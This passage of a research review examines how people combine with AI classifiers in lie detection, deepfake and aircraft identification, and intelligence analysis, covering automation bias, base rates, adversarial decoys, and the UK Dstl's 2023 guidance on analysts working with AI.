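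The researchers then recruited 586 judges to rate 325 of those remaining statements on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". The unaided judges started with the slider in the middle. A second group started with it at the classifier's estimate and could move it anywhere. A third group also started there but could move the slider by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings of about three judges for each statement.

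| Who judged | Overall accuracy | Lies caught | Honest statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to a 10-point change | 67% | 60% | 74% |

Judges who could overrule the classifier wiped out its advantage. They turned 114 of its correct verdicts into errors and corrected only 51 of its mistakes. Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias, because these judges moved lies towards the truthful end almost twice as far as they moved honest statements. But the judges may simply have ignored the classifier. It had already placed lies nearer the deceptive end, so anyone who disregarded the starting position would have moved lies further than honest statements. These judges' results are also almost identical to those of people who never saw the classifier's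 estimates. The judges had little reason to defer to the classifier, since the instructions described an AI programme "trained on some statements" without stating how accurate it was.

The 10-point limit preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, mainly because it stopped the judges from changing much. They corrected 23 errors and introduced 28. To see whether people helped where the classifier was unsure, the researchers looked separately at 180 statements that it had scored between 40% and 60%. The classifier judged 62% of these correctly, compared with 59% for the limited judges and 55% for the unrestricted ones. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that people helped. The peer-reviewed version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), has the same conclusion.

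The researchers had hoped people would notice implausible details, such as a traveller's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But the judges were strangers reading about someone's private plans, and often couldn't know what was normal for that person. An analyst who has studied a country's army for ten years should notice more, so the experiment probably underestimates what a specialist could add.

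### Confident accusations

People might defer more if they knew how good the tool was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested this with a fictitious AI in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They recruited 493 people and kept the 373 who passed attention and quality checks. Each participant judged ten accounts, some with embedded lies, of surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work.

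Each account came with an AI verdict on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth). The researchers generated these verdicts from the correct answers, so that the AI was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. They also varied the AI's confidence across five levels, from "indecisive" (within 10 points of the middle) to "very confident" (at least 40 points from it). Participants gave their own rating on the same scale, starting from zero.

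The main measure was the gap between the participant's rating and the AI's. Participants' ratings averaged 19.4 points more trusting than the AI's when it called an account a lie, and 5.3 points less trusting when it called an account true. The difference between these averages is medium (d = 0.55, or roughly half a standard deviation). The AI's accuracy mattered less. When it called an account a lie, the gap averaged 21.8 points with the 54% accurate tool and 17.0 with the 89% accurate tool, a small difference (d = 0.13).

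The gap was also wider when the AI was more confident, which the researchers had not expected with the accurate tool. After an accusation by the 89% tool, the gap rose from about 8 points for indecisive verdicts to 26 for very confident ones. With the 54% tool, it rose from about 6 points to nearly 40.

The paper's title makes this sound more perverse than it was. Some of the widening comes from how the gap is calculated, because a participant who ignored the AI and left the slider at zero would have been about 5 points from an indecisive verdict and 45 from a very confident one. Adding the average gap to the middle of each confidence band gives a rough estimate of people's ratings. With the 89% tool, the average rating after an accusation moved from about +3 when the AI was indecisive to about −19 when it was very confident. People became more suspicious as the AI's confidence rose, but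 their ratings moved much less than its verdicts did. With the 54% tool, their ratings stayed near zero, which is a sensible response to a tool barely better than chance.

On the same rough calculation, people gave less weight to verdicts of lying than to verdicts of truth. When the 89% tool gave a very confident verdict of truth, the average rating was about +30, compared with −19 for an equally confident verdict of lying.

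Loconte, Monaro and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies. Participants who rated themselves above the AI tended to disagree with it more (a correlation of 0.34). But they gave these ratings after the task, so disagreeing with the AI may have raised their opinion of themselves. Adding the ratings to the statistical model also left the main effects almost unchanged. People's opinion of their own ability may help explain why some disagree with the AI more than others, but it doesn't explain why the same person discounts its accusations more than its favourable verdicts.

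The other explanation, truth bias together with a dislike of making false accusations, fits the asymmetry better, though the experiment didn't test it directly. Participants received no bonus for being right, and they didn't know what would happen to someone they called a liar. The finding that the tool's accuracy altered the combined effect of confidence and accusation disappeared when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded.

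Participants with the 89% tool performed worse than the tool alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared to 0.90. Caution alone can't explain the gap, because AUC depends only on the order in which someone ranks the statements. If participants had toned down all the tool's verdicts by the same proportion, they would still have scored 0.90. With the 54% tool, participants scored 0.57, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the tool's 0.54. However, the 89% tool was imaginary, and no real classifier is known to come close to its accuracy on embedded lies, so analysts may well be right to discount a confident accusation from a real text classifier.

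### Who asks for a verdict, and who follows it

Not all analysts will use a lie-detection tool. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 2,040 people to each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgement. The classifier was right 67% of the time but leaned heavily towards labelling statements as lies. It caught 81% of the lies but recognised only 53% of the honest statements.

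Without the classifier, judges made accusations 19% of the time and were right in 46% of cases. Judges who saw its verdict automatically made accusations 30% of the time and were right in 56% of cases. Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% of them did. When the verdict was "lie", buyers followed it 85% of the time, while people who saw it automatically followed it only 40% of the time. Buyers were right in 58% of cases, which was still less accurate than the classifier alone.

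People who paid for the verdict were probably readier to follow it in the first place, so their trust may not have come from choosing to see it. A rough calculation by von Schenk and colleagues supports this explanation. If about 30% of the people who were shown the verdict without choosing to see it behaved like buyers, and the rest ignored it, the total number of accusations would be close to what the researchers observed. An office that makes such a tool optional might end up with a few analysts who nearly always follow it and many who never look at it. This is a guess, because calling a report deceptive has different consequences for professionals than docking a stranger's bonus had for the participants.

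How a classifier's output is displayed also affects people's accuracy. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested this on the flawed hotel review collection, using a classifier that was 87% accurate. Each version of the display was shown to 80 online workers, who judged 20 reviews each. Unaided workers were right 51% of the time. Seeing the classifier's verdict raised this to 62%, and adding a note that it was about 87% accurate raised it to 75%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier worked almost as well as the note, at 73%. In every version, workers were less accurate than the classifier alone.

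Some of this trust was unwarranted. Workers agreed with the classifier more often when the display highlighted random words. They also agreed more when a note falsely stated that its accuracy was 50% than when there was no note. Adding the explanation "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of that effect. Because the classifier was usually right, almost anything that made people agree with it improved their scores. If the tool were fooled, the same displays would make people accept more of its errors.

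### When combinations beat both partners

Lie detection is an example of a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did roughly 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but roughly 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. AI assistance can therefore improve people's work and still leave them doing worse than the AI alone.

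The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but beat both by 0.46 when people were better alone. One set of experiments used the same display and equally accurate AI for different tasks. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

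Judging a single statement from its wording is clearly more like the hotel review task. Working out a state's deception plan may be more like the bird task, since a specialist knows a lot that the tool doesn't. The bird result therefore gives some reason for optimism about analysts, but the evidence is indirect.

How the work is divided may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide newer evidence from 420 papers on generative AI. The combinations again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.35). Dividing the work was associated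 with better results on both comparisons, but this is only a correlation. AI agents also found and read the papers with little human checking, and only 171 of the 1,955 results could be compared with AI working alone. Dividing the work is still a plausible lead for deception analysis. Loconte, Festor and colleagues suggest that software could count features such as verifiable details, instead of giving a verdict. An analyst could then check those details against other sources.

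### One thousand reports

Deception is probably much rarer in the reports an analyst reviews than in these experiments, where about half the statements were lies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, and a tool correctly classifies 70% of the deceptive reports and 70% of the genuine ones. It flags 35 deceptive reports and 285 genuine ones, so only about one in nine of its 320 alarms is correct.

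The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a report is deceptive are 1 to 19. A deceptive report has a 70% chance of setting off the alarm and a genuine one has a 30% chance, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises them to about 1 to 8. An analyst can replace the 1 to 19 with their own estimate for a particular source, which might be much higher for a defector the service already suspects.

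In a laboratory sample with equal numbers of lies and honest statements, 70% of the same tool's alarms would be right. Researchers like balanced samples because they provide plenty of lies to study and set the score for guessing at 50%. But these samples have only one honest statement for every lie, which leaves few chances for false alarms. Loconte, Festor and colleagues also estimate that when 90% of a dataset belongs to one category, the average classifier is right 83.6% of the time, less than the 90% it would score by always giving the more common answer.

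When lies are rare, the worse judge can even have the higher accuracy. If the error rates in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment stayed the same but only 5% of statements were lies, their classifier would be right about 61% of the time. The people who could overrule it could barely tell lies from honest statements, yet they would be right about 73% of the time, only because they accused less often. Someone who never accused anybody would be right 95% of the time but would miss every lie.

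A tool that is right 70% of the time can still help an analyst decide what to read first. In the example, the tool flags about a third of the reports, including 35 of the 50 deceptive ones. The other 15 are among the 680 it passes as genuine. If the adversary has learned which cues the tool relies on, those 15 may include the reports that matter most.

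## Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

Analysts sometimes notice when the AI is wrong, and people who can do the task well without help seem to notice more often. The experiments closest to intelligence work used members of the public and officer cadets, so they don't measure how often serving analysts catch wrong outputs. Interviews with intelligence professionals cover only the errors that somebody caught. The subject has also had little attention. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust between people and machines.

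### Wrong labels and missing labels

Automation bias can lead analysts to act on a wrong output (a commission error) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an omission error). An adversary can provoke both at once, using decoys for commission errors and camouflage for omission errors.

*Trustable AI* (Dorton and Harper, 2021) describes a commission error aboard a US aircraft carrier that was preparing for deployment off Virginia. The software automatically gave each contact the most dangerous identity that it could not rule out. A junior watchstander who did not know about this setting reported a dangerous but unlikely aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations. The officer then used information from outside the tool, including the ship's position, the range and other intelligence, to work out that the threat could not be there.

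Omission errors are harder to trace because there is no alert to look back at. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) quotes an intelligence professional who could not tell whether the AI had missed something or a colleague had dismissed its flag.

Heavy workloads and short deadlines encourage both errors, because checking an output takes time. A tool's record of being right also encourages them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for deception analysis because an adversary can leave a tool alone for months, until analysts are used to it being right, and then deceive it once.

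Who will take the blame also matters. Kahn's team cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same outcome. An analyst who misses something the tool also missed may therefore feel fairly safe from blame. Responsibility can also become unclear when an organisation routinely accepts automated settings, because no particular person has decided to trust them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the Patriot, a US air defence missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

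### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which something obscured part of the aircraft.

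In most of the timed rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way. But the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so both advisers were right only about half the time, however they were described. Participants could not have discovered this in the practice rounds.

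Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their background in AI made a modest difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

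The top of that curve depends on only 25 of the 9,000 people, those who answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. The researchers also measured all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. They do report some evidence on accuracy. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with a stronger AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

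The bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct out of 5 practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source that might be more accurate, and can't be expected to notice when it is wrong. Participants who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. With AI advice, participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time and could not see one of the three features. Following the advice was often reasonable in those rounds too, because the picture alone might not be enough to determine the answer.

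Kahn's team repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for commission errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the team considered only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as sex, AI background and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

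Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public had taken the survey in 2022, so the cadets had three more years to get used to AI and its mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for some of this difference in skill, but no adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from that of the three extra years.

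Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested, while the young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it is certainly more sensible to rely on a tested tool than an untested one. But the advice was right half the time under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a label that had no bearing on the advice's accuracy. An analyst could make a similar mistake with a tool that has passed honest tests, because the results would no longer describe how well it works if an adversary later deceived it.

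The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of rounds and the public in about 45%, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. These figures are probably much too high. The cadet figure comes from 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but 516 is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been correct in about half of those. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, cadets would have rejected it about nine times in ten. It is much more likely that in most of the 229 rounds, cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

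The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice. This is a serious limitation for deception analysis, where analysts are often misled because the tool flags nothing. The cadets' low rate of commission errors is an encouraging sign that future officers might reject a wrong label on an object they can see and check, but it gives little idea of what they would do with an image that had no label.

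### What intelligence professionals remember

Interviews can cover problems that are hard to stage in an experiment. Dorton studied 30 incidents in which people working in US intelligence had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The participants, who included collectors and analysts, came from many organisations and specialities. Dorton and Harper had earlier described nine incidents from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

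Understanding how the tool worked was a factor in eight of the nine naval incidents, including all five losses of trust. One signals intelligence collector knew that a system was good at flagging things worth a look but poor at classifying them, and used it only for flagging. Search and rescue planners using a mapping product that had received bad data could not find the errors because they didn't understand the theory behind the product.

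In two of Dorton's incidents, people lost trust in the AI because their colleagues could no longer tell when it was performing badly. The colleagues had come to depend on it and had stopped learning or practising the skills needed to check it. One participant said "they aren't able to pick out errors". This is worrying for any service that hopes its analysts will catch the AI's errors, because they may get worse at it the longer they use the tool. Two incidents are not enough to show how common this is.

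Analysts may also notice an error too late. Another participant's team needed a month or longer to work out an answer by hand, and by then other people had "already latched on to the AI output". The team's answer was a range, which people found less satisfying than the AI's single number. The analysts had to tell these people to go back to their bosses and admit they had been wrong. A delay this long would be enough for a deceiver who only needs to be believed for a few weeks, as Khrushchev did in 1962.

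People also come to trust tools for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. One of Dorton and Harper's participants began to trust a tool before using it because the rest of the team already trusted it. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, quotes a user who wanted a "sleek, user friendly" interface more than a better algorithm. A colleague's recommendation is better evidence than a sleek interface, but neither would change if an adversary started to deceive the tool.

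Some participants raised concerns about how the training data had been labelled. In one project, the analysts who labelled it had to choose a label even when they were unsure, and could not record how confident they were. A model trained on such labels can be confidently wrong even when no adversary has interfered. It may also make deception harder to recognise, because analysts who are used to ordinary errors could easily mistake a planted error for an ordinary one.

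Dorton's incidents can't give an error rate because people remember dramatic events and can't describe errors they never noticed. The interviews are more useful for showing what people relied on when they did notice an error: knowledge of the tool, knowledge of the subject, or another source's independent conclusion. Dorton and Harper add that research on trust had not yet adequately addressed adversaries' ability to deceive AI.

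### When the AI is wrong about a video

In 2022, Groh and colleagues published an experiment on deepfakes, videos that AI has altered or generated. Participants judged whether a video was fake, saw a detection model's estimate, and could then revise their judgement. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that participants were right 66% of the time before they saw the estimate and 73% afterwards, and that the model was right 65% of the time.

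That would be a case of the combination beating both partners, but the comparison may be misleading. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which uses judgements of 54 videos from the same experiment, half of them deepfakes, reports an AUC of 0.95 for the model. A model that ranks videos this well should classify far more than 65% of them correctly. The 65% figure probably comes from a different, harder set of videos. If so, the model alone may have done better than people and model together on the videos that people saw.

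Seeing the model's estimate helped people on average, but *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that misleading outputs could push them towards wrong decisions. The 7-point gain is therefore the errors people fixed minus the correct answers they abandoned.

These participants also knew that they were looking for fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been warned about fakes were right only 51% of the time. The two studies differ in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. An analyst who is watching a video for its content, with no particular reason to doubt it, is probably closer to the people who had not been warned.

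*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what people do when the AI is wrong. It reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including the deepfake experiment and others on false news headlines, fake hotel reviews and medical images. The AI was right 77% of the time.

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Out of every 100 cases overall, people kept a wrong answer despite good advice in about 14 and gave up a right answer because of bad advice in about 3, so under-reliance caused many more errors than over-reliance in these datasets.

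Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that correct AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3. Advice therefore helps on balance only if the AI is right more often than it is wrong. If an adversary could make a tool wrong more often than right about a particular type of object, analysts who reacted as these participants did would do better to ignore its advice on that type. But they might not notice the problem, because the tool's overall accuracy might barely change.

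In all of these experiments, the AI's errors were either accidental or assigned at random by the researchers. But an adversary who deceives an AI chooses what it gets wrong, so the errors can all fall on the objects that matter most. A decoy that fools the AI may also have been made to fool the analyst.

### Shared mistakes

How well an analyst can make up for a tool's errors depends on how often they both miss the same things. If the analyst catches everything the tool flags, the number of items the team misses equals the number the tool misses multiplied by the analyst's miss rate on those items.

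For example, an adversary might set out 100 decoys, of which the tool misses 20. An analyst who examines those 20 independently and misses 30% of them leaves 6 undetected. Another analyst takes the lack of an alert as a sign that the equipment is real, misses 80% of the 20, and leaves 16 undetected. Both do better than an analyst with no tool, who misses 30 of the 100. The adversary might then improve the decoys so that the tool misses 60.

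| Decoys missed by the tool | Missed with an independent analyst | Missed with a swayed analyst | Missed by an analyst with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 16 | 30 |
| 60 | 18 | 48 | 30 |

The independent analyst still benefits from the tool, but the swayed analyst now does much worse than someone without it. The swayed analyst falls behind once the tool misses more than about 38 of the 100 decoys. On ordinary material, the tool cuts the swayed analyst's misses from 30 to 16, so an office that measured performance only on such material would see the improvement and have no warning of what would happen under attack.

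The 80% miss rate is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, wrong advice led people to give up a correct answer about 20% of the time. An analyst who would miss 30% unaided, and then gave up a fifth of the remaining correct judgements, would miss 44%, or about 26 of the 60 decoys. That is slightly better than having no tool. But people in the aircraft and deepfake experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst who scans a screen for labels may never look closely enough at the unlabelled places to form a judgement about them. That analyst's miss rate could well approach 80%.

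The 30% miss rate may be too low, because people and AI often find the same items difficult even when neither influences the other. For cases where one person disagreed with the AI, Berger and colleagues checked the answers of other people who had not seen its output. These people were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. If an independent analyst missed half of the 20 decoys that the tool missed, 10 would go undetected instead of 6.

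The overlap between analysts' mistakes and the AI's varies by task and tool. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) compared people with a detector on 40 videos and found a modest tendency for both to judge the same videos correctly (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This tendency disappeared in a larger set of 94 videos, though the human judgements in that set were predictions from a statistical model. A tool that relies on different clues from the analyst should share fewer of the analyst's mistakes, which makes it more useful to the analyst than its accuracy alone would suggest. An adversary who copies several signatures at once, as PLA writers recommend, would increase the overlap again.

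The example also assumes that the analyst accepts every correct flag. If the independent analyst dismissed one in ten of the tool's 80 correct flags, they would miss another 8 decoys, raising the total missed from 6 to 14. An analyst who judges unflagged items independently can therefore lose most of the advantage of doing so by dismissing correct flags.

### Why some people follow the AI and others ignore it

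People followed wrong advice in the aircraft experiments, while participants in the lie-detection experiments mostly discounted good advice. Part of the difference arises because an accurate tool gives people more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The advisers in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments were wrong half the time, so participants had many chances to rely on them too much.

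Self-confidence explains more of it. Many people in the aircraft survey had just learnt from five rounds of feedback that they were bad at the task. People who judge whether a story is true might also perform close to chance, but they get no such feedback and have been judging stories all their lives. Analysts usually have good reason to be confident about their own subject. That confidence should help them resist a wrong label, but it may also lead them to dismiss a correct one that contradicts their last assessment.

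Information about a tool's accuracy affects some people more than others. Cadets responded to a vague statement about testing, and Lai and Tan's hotel review participants relied much more on a classifier when they knew how accurate it was. But in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, accuracy made little difference to how people treated the AI's accusations. MITRE notes that people will work around a tool they distrust, or refuse to use it, however well it performs. A stated accuracy probably matters most to people who have no strong opinion already.

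Accusing someone has consequences that labelling an aircraft in a survey does not. The lie-detection participants had to call a person a liar, and they gave more weight to the AI's judgment when it rated a statement as true than when it rated it as a lie. The same preference could lead an analyst to accept the absence of a warning, which requires no action, and to question a warning, which means telling colleagues that a valued source is a plant. Relying too much on the tool when it gives no warning and too little when it does would both lead to missed deceptions. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it would not apply everywhere. A watchstander who fears an incoming missile has good reason to report a doubtful threat, and a service led by someone like Angleton would already be quick to make accusations.

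Stress can also make people either more or less reliant on automation. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Time pressure usually makes people depend more on automation, but it seems not to have done so here, where the crew already believed they were under attack.

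One bad experience can push a person from trusting a tool too much towards trusting it too little. After the false alarm on the carrier, the watchstander who had trusted the software too readily became afraid to make decisive calls. It took nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust, and Dorton and Harper worry that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat in the meantime. An adversary could try to cause this loss of trust by setting off false alarms with cheap decoys until analysts stop believing the tool, then moving the real equipment.

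## What does the UK defence laboratory advise on analysts working with AI?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's science organisation, advises teams to design AI around how analysts actually think, and to find out where their data came from before relying on a tool's analysis of it. This advice comes from its 2023 guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, which is useful on data and expert judgement but mentions deception only once, in brackets. Dstl was also much more concerned about analysts distrusting good tools than about them trusting bad ones.

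### An informal guide

The guide is one of Dstl's "biscuit books", which it describes as simple guides to dip into over a cup of tea and a biscuit. The government publishes it as guidance, but it sets no requirements. Dstl wrote it for anyone interested in the subject and thinks its principles could help designers, developers, regulators, users and assessors.

To prepare its advice, Dstl staff interviewed and watched intelligence experts as they worked with old systems and new AI. They also talked to analysts outside defence and read many books on analysis and decision-making. They had tried controlled experiments but found them less helpful than they had hoped. The advice comes from contact with working analysts, which most of the lie-detection and deepfake experiments lacked. Dstl doesn't report how many people it spoke to, which tools they used or how often the tools were wrong. It also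 doesn't describe anyone trying to deceive the analysts.

Dstl does not appear to have revised or replaced the guide by late 2026. It did update its first biscuit book on AI, and *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning* (2025) lists nine new sections. In February 2026, Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* still referred readers to the 2023 guide. The article describes AiTASHA, a two-year, £1.25 million project led by Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute. Its tools will recommend which data analysts should review first and what new data to collect. Stray feared that feedback from analysts' own habits would narrow both of these choices. Dstl says the AI will be explainable and defensible, but doesn't discuss how an adversary might manipulate its recommendations.

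### Puzzles, mysteries and the data pyramid

Dstl uses the political scientist Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Analysts can solve a puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, by getting more information, and they can check the answer. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, depends on human behaviour. Analysts can only watch for relevant events and try to work out how they fit together.

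Deception complicates this, because more information solves a puzzle only if the information can be trusted. Whether there is a gun in a field is a puzzle until someone suspects a decoy, and then the analyst also has to ask what the adversary wants people to believe. Analysts can also easily mistake a puzzle for a mystery. Whether there were missiles in Cuba on 19 September 1962 was a puzzle that photographs could have solved, but the American estimate treated it as a mystery about what Khrushchev would dare to do.

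Dstl also criticises the "data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid", which UK defence often uses. In this model, processing turns data into information, information into knowledge, and knowledge into wisdom. Dstl objects that the model doesn't explain how this happens, and adds that people produce most data in a particular context and for a reason. Crime figures, for example, depend on whether a police officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning, and crimes that the officer prevents may not appear in them.

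Suppose a sensor records pixels, a tool labels them "howitzer", an analyst counts six howitzers and reports an artillery battery, and a commander prepares for an attack. Each step adds meaning, but if the howitzers are rubber decoys, no amount of processing makes the conclusion true.

Dstl wants teams to have a "theory of knowledge", an account of how they would know whether a judgement was right and what could make it wrong. A Soviet operation shows why this matters. In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) recalls that KGB officers in London in the early 1980s had to count the lights left on late at the Ministry of Defence. The theory was that more lights meant officials were more likely to be planning a strike on the Soviet Union. If the theory was wrong, an officer could count the lights perfectly and still learn nothing about British plans.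 The British could also have faked the evidence by switching lights on or off.

Dstl starts from the philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, while acknowledging that it has critics. The definition helps with the case of John McCone, whose belief about missiles in Cuba was true although part of his justification was bad. Deception, by contrast, usually gives analysts good reasons to believe something false.

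### Knowledge, psychology and systems

Dstl found that people had tried to improve intelligence analysis in three ways, and that adding AI without sorting out the differences between them caused more confusion.

The knowledge approach concentrates on data and what analysts can conclude from it. It fails when people process data without understanding its history. A team can spend months "cleaning" a dataset and remove the details that gave it meaning. For instance, a team cleaning a collection of vehicle photographs might delete the badly lit ones, including the one in which shadows cast by the seams reveal that a vehicle is a decoy.

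The psychological approach considers the analyst's skill, experience, tiredness and biases. Dstl worries that constant talk of bias can replace healthy scepticism with "overwhelming self-doubt". The systems approach relies on procedures, training and shared tools, which help an organisation keep an overview but can become more important than the people using them. Dstl gives the example of the intelligence cycle, in which staff direct, collect, process and disseminate in that order, as though data were a raw material on a production line. In practice, analysts often test ideas and build a general picture at the same time.

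Cuba fits Dstl's argument fairly well, though Dstl doesn't give a worked example in which one approach failed and a combination succeeded. The CIA's demand for photographs and senior officials' reluctance to risk flights were each reasonable, but together they left the San Cristóbal report without corroboration. The estimate's experienced drafters expected Soviet caution, so they had little reason to worry about the gap.

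### Can an analyst trust intuition?

Dstl thinks AI designers have often sided with the critics of intuition in an old argument about expertise. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were nearly always more accurate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later documented many errors in quick, intuitive judgements. Richards Heuer of the CIA applied this research to intelligence. He promoted structured analytic techniques, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, as a way to correct fast intuition with slow reasoning. Later work used computers to supply that reasoning.

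Dstl contrasts this with naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide under pressure in their real work. Kahneman and Klein describe one of its founding studies in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Gary Klein and his colleagues expected fire commanders to compare two options before acting, but the commanders usually considered only one. They recognised the situation as similar to earlier ones, thought of a plausible action and imagined how it would turn out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and if they could not fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

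Dstl argues that analysts in a fast-moving crisis may have nothing better than intuition, and that treating reasoning as superior creates a false opposition between the two. It also questions whether analysts should always try to disprove their hypotheses. A soldier who sees an enemy raise a gun has no time to do this. But someone examining a suspected decoy often has more time, and has more need of contradictory evidence, because a deceiver can supply plenty of evidence that supports the false story. At Rabta, an analyst exposed the staged fire with a structured method like Heuer's.

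Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides of this argument, and in 2009 they reported that they mostly agreed. Intuition becomes reliable when the environment provides valid cues and a person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Feeling confident is not a good sign of being right. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. People can also be expert in only part of their job. Auditors, for example, can be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

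This suggests trusting a photo interpreter's identification of a vehicle more than an all-source analyst's intuition about a government's intentions. But Shanteau's list is more than thirty years old, and skill with ordinary photographs may not extend to photographs of decoys.

There is a good case for intuition even when an adversary is trying to deceive. Decoy makers copy the features they know about, and some of an expert's cues may not be written down, which makes them much harder to steal than a checklist. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who noticed life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers took the nurses through particular cases and found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. An interpreter who has studied real artillery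 for years might similarly sense that a battery is parked too neatly.

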